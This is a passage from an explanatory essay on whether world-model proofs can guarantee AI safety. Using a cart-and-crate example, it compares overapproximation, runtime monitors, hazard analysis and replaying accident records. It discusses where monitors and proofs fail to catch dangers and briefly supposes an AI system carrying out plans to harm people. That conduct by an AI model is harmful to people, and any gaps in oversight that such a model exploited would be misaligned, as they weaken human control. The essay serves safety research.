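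Ammann deals with the complexity of the world mainly by overapproximation, which means the model doesn't have to be precise as long as it allows everything that could really happen. To show that a virus can't infect people, for example, Ammann would check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, without simulating a whole body. Because the check is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It would cover only infection, so a sequence that codes for a toxin would need a separate check.

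The crate causes the same difficulty, because the model would contain no crate even if the modeller let pedestrians appear at any moment. When the real cart goes at a clear crossing and the crate hits someone, the only step available in the model leads to "crossed", where nobody is hurt. The full model therefore doesn't overapproximate the street, even though it describes the pedestrians perfectly. The modeller could allow for unknown dangers by letting anything happen after Go, but then every cart that moves would fail. Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that sound, non-vacuous overapproximations are feasible. That criticism goes too far for a small closed system, but it's a reasonable worry about a city.

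Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty. The right allowance for the crate is 0.02 per start, and including it would correctly put the careful policy over the limit. But to find that figure, the modeller has to know about the crate or have a record of injuries from all causes. It takes about 3,000 starts without an injury to show from experience alone that all the missing dangers together have a probability below 0.001. That record would support the limit without a proof, at least for the same policy on the same street.

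They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated plans to harm people, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This may be true for deliberate harm, although the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system. The argument doesn't apply to the crate, which falls without anyone planning it.

Monitoring the system while it runs works better, but only after something has gone wrong. A camera pointed at the crossing would never show the crate. A weight sensor would detect that the cart had become lighter, and a backup controller could then halt it, but by then the crate would have hit someone. On average, that injury happens on the 50th start. In a fleet, one alarm could stop all the other carts, so monitoring can prevent much repeated harm. It protects much less well against a harm too large to allow even once. A sensor that detected the crate shifting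 could prevent the first injury, but only if someone had thought to fit one.

Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring, but says it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. This seems a little unfair, because the guarantee was always conditional on the world model being accurate, and monitoring can test whether it is.

Hazard analysis is the best way to find hazards like the crate. Safety engineers list the ways a system could hurt someone, ideally before anyone builds a formal model. In a fault tree, for example, they start with an injury and work backwards through its possible causes. If the injury is "someone near the cart gets hurt", they will ask what could hit that person, and the crate is an obvious answer, but a modeller who starts from the cart's choice between Go and Wait has no particular reason to think of it.

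Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that developers should start by asking what could go wrong. A proof is still useful afterwards, because a verifier can check every combination of the listed dangers, which people do badly by hand. But analysts doing a hazard analysis think to list the crate partly because carts have been dropping their loads for centuries. They have much less experience with a new kind of AI system.

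### Replay known accidents

Accident records supply dangers that nobody has to imagine. The modeller can use them to test the world model as follows:

1. Write down the conditions before the accident, what the system did, and who got hurt.
2. Remove the policy and fix the actions to those in the record. (The careful policy would avoid most collisions, so replaying an accident with it would show nothing about the model.)
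3. Ask the solver for a run that matches the record.
4. Check that the specification counts the end of that run as harm.

For the crossing, three records would give three different results:

| Accident | Result in the full model | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The cart drove into a person it had seen | The solver finds a matching run | None |
| A person stepped out after a clear look | The states exist, but no transition connects them | Add the transition |
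| The crate fell on someone | The model has no way to describe it | Add the crate, and count the injury as harm |

A failed replay shows that the proof doesn't cover something that has happened. The modeller then has to extend the model or give evidence that the accident can't happen again, such as a photograph of the new strap. If the model is a learned simulator, one failure is weaker evidence, because the simulator might produce the accident on a later attempt. Repeated failures are still a bad sign, as with the driving models that generated only about a tenth of real collisions.

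Reproducing an accident shows only that the model allows that accident, not that it includes any other danger. The understated model also reproduces the collision, even though it makes people on the crossing 1,000 times rarer than they are. A model in which anything can happen reproduces every accident on record.

Nobody seems to have tried this test on a guaranteed safe AI claim, but *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) did something similar for software. The researchers recreated known memory defects in 73 units of code from four operating systems for small devices, then wrote a proof for each unit to see whether the verifier would report an error. It detected 74% of the defects, detected another 9% when it explored longer runs, and missed the other 17%. The proofs also exposed 19 previously unknown defects.

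Ordinary records of what a system did are also useful. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes using trace validation on a cloud platform to check whether the formal specification allows the real system's recorded behavior. A mismatch means that either the system or the specification is wrong. Trace validation, model checking and conventional tests together uncovered serious bugs before they affected users.

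Someone should hold back some of the accident records until the modeller has finished a first version of the model, since it's easy to add a crate to the model after reading about an accident that involved one. If the model then reproduces 17 of 20 held-back accidents, it will probably miss about 15% of similar accidents in future, though 20 records give only a rough estimate. Records from older machines, human operators and near misses can add to the sample. This test can't show whether the model misses a kind of accident that has never happened, because there is no record to replay.
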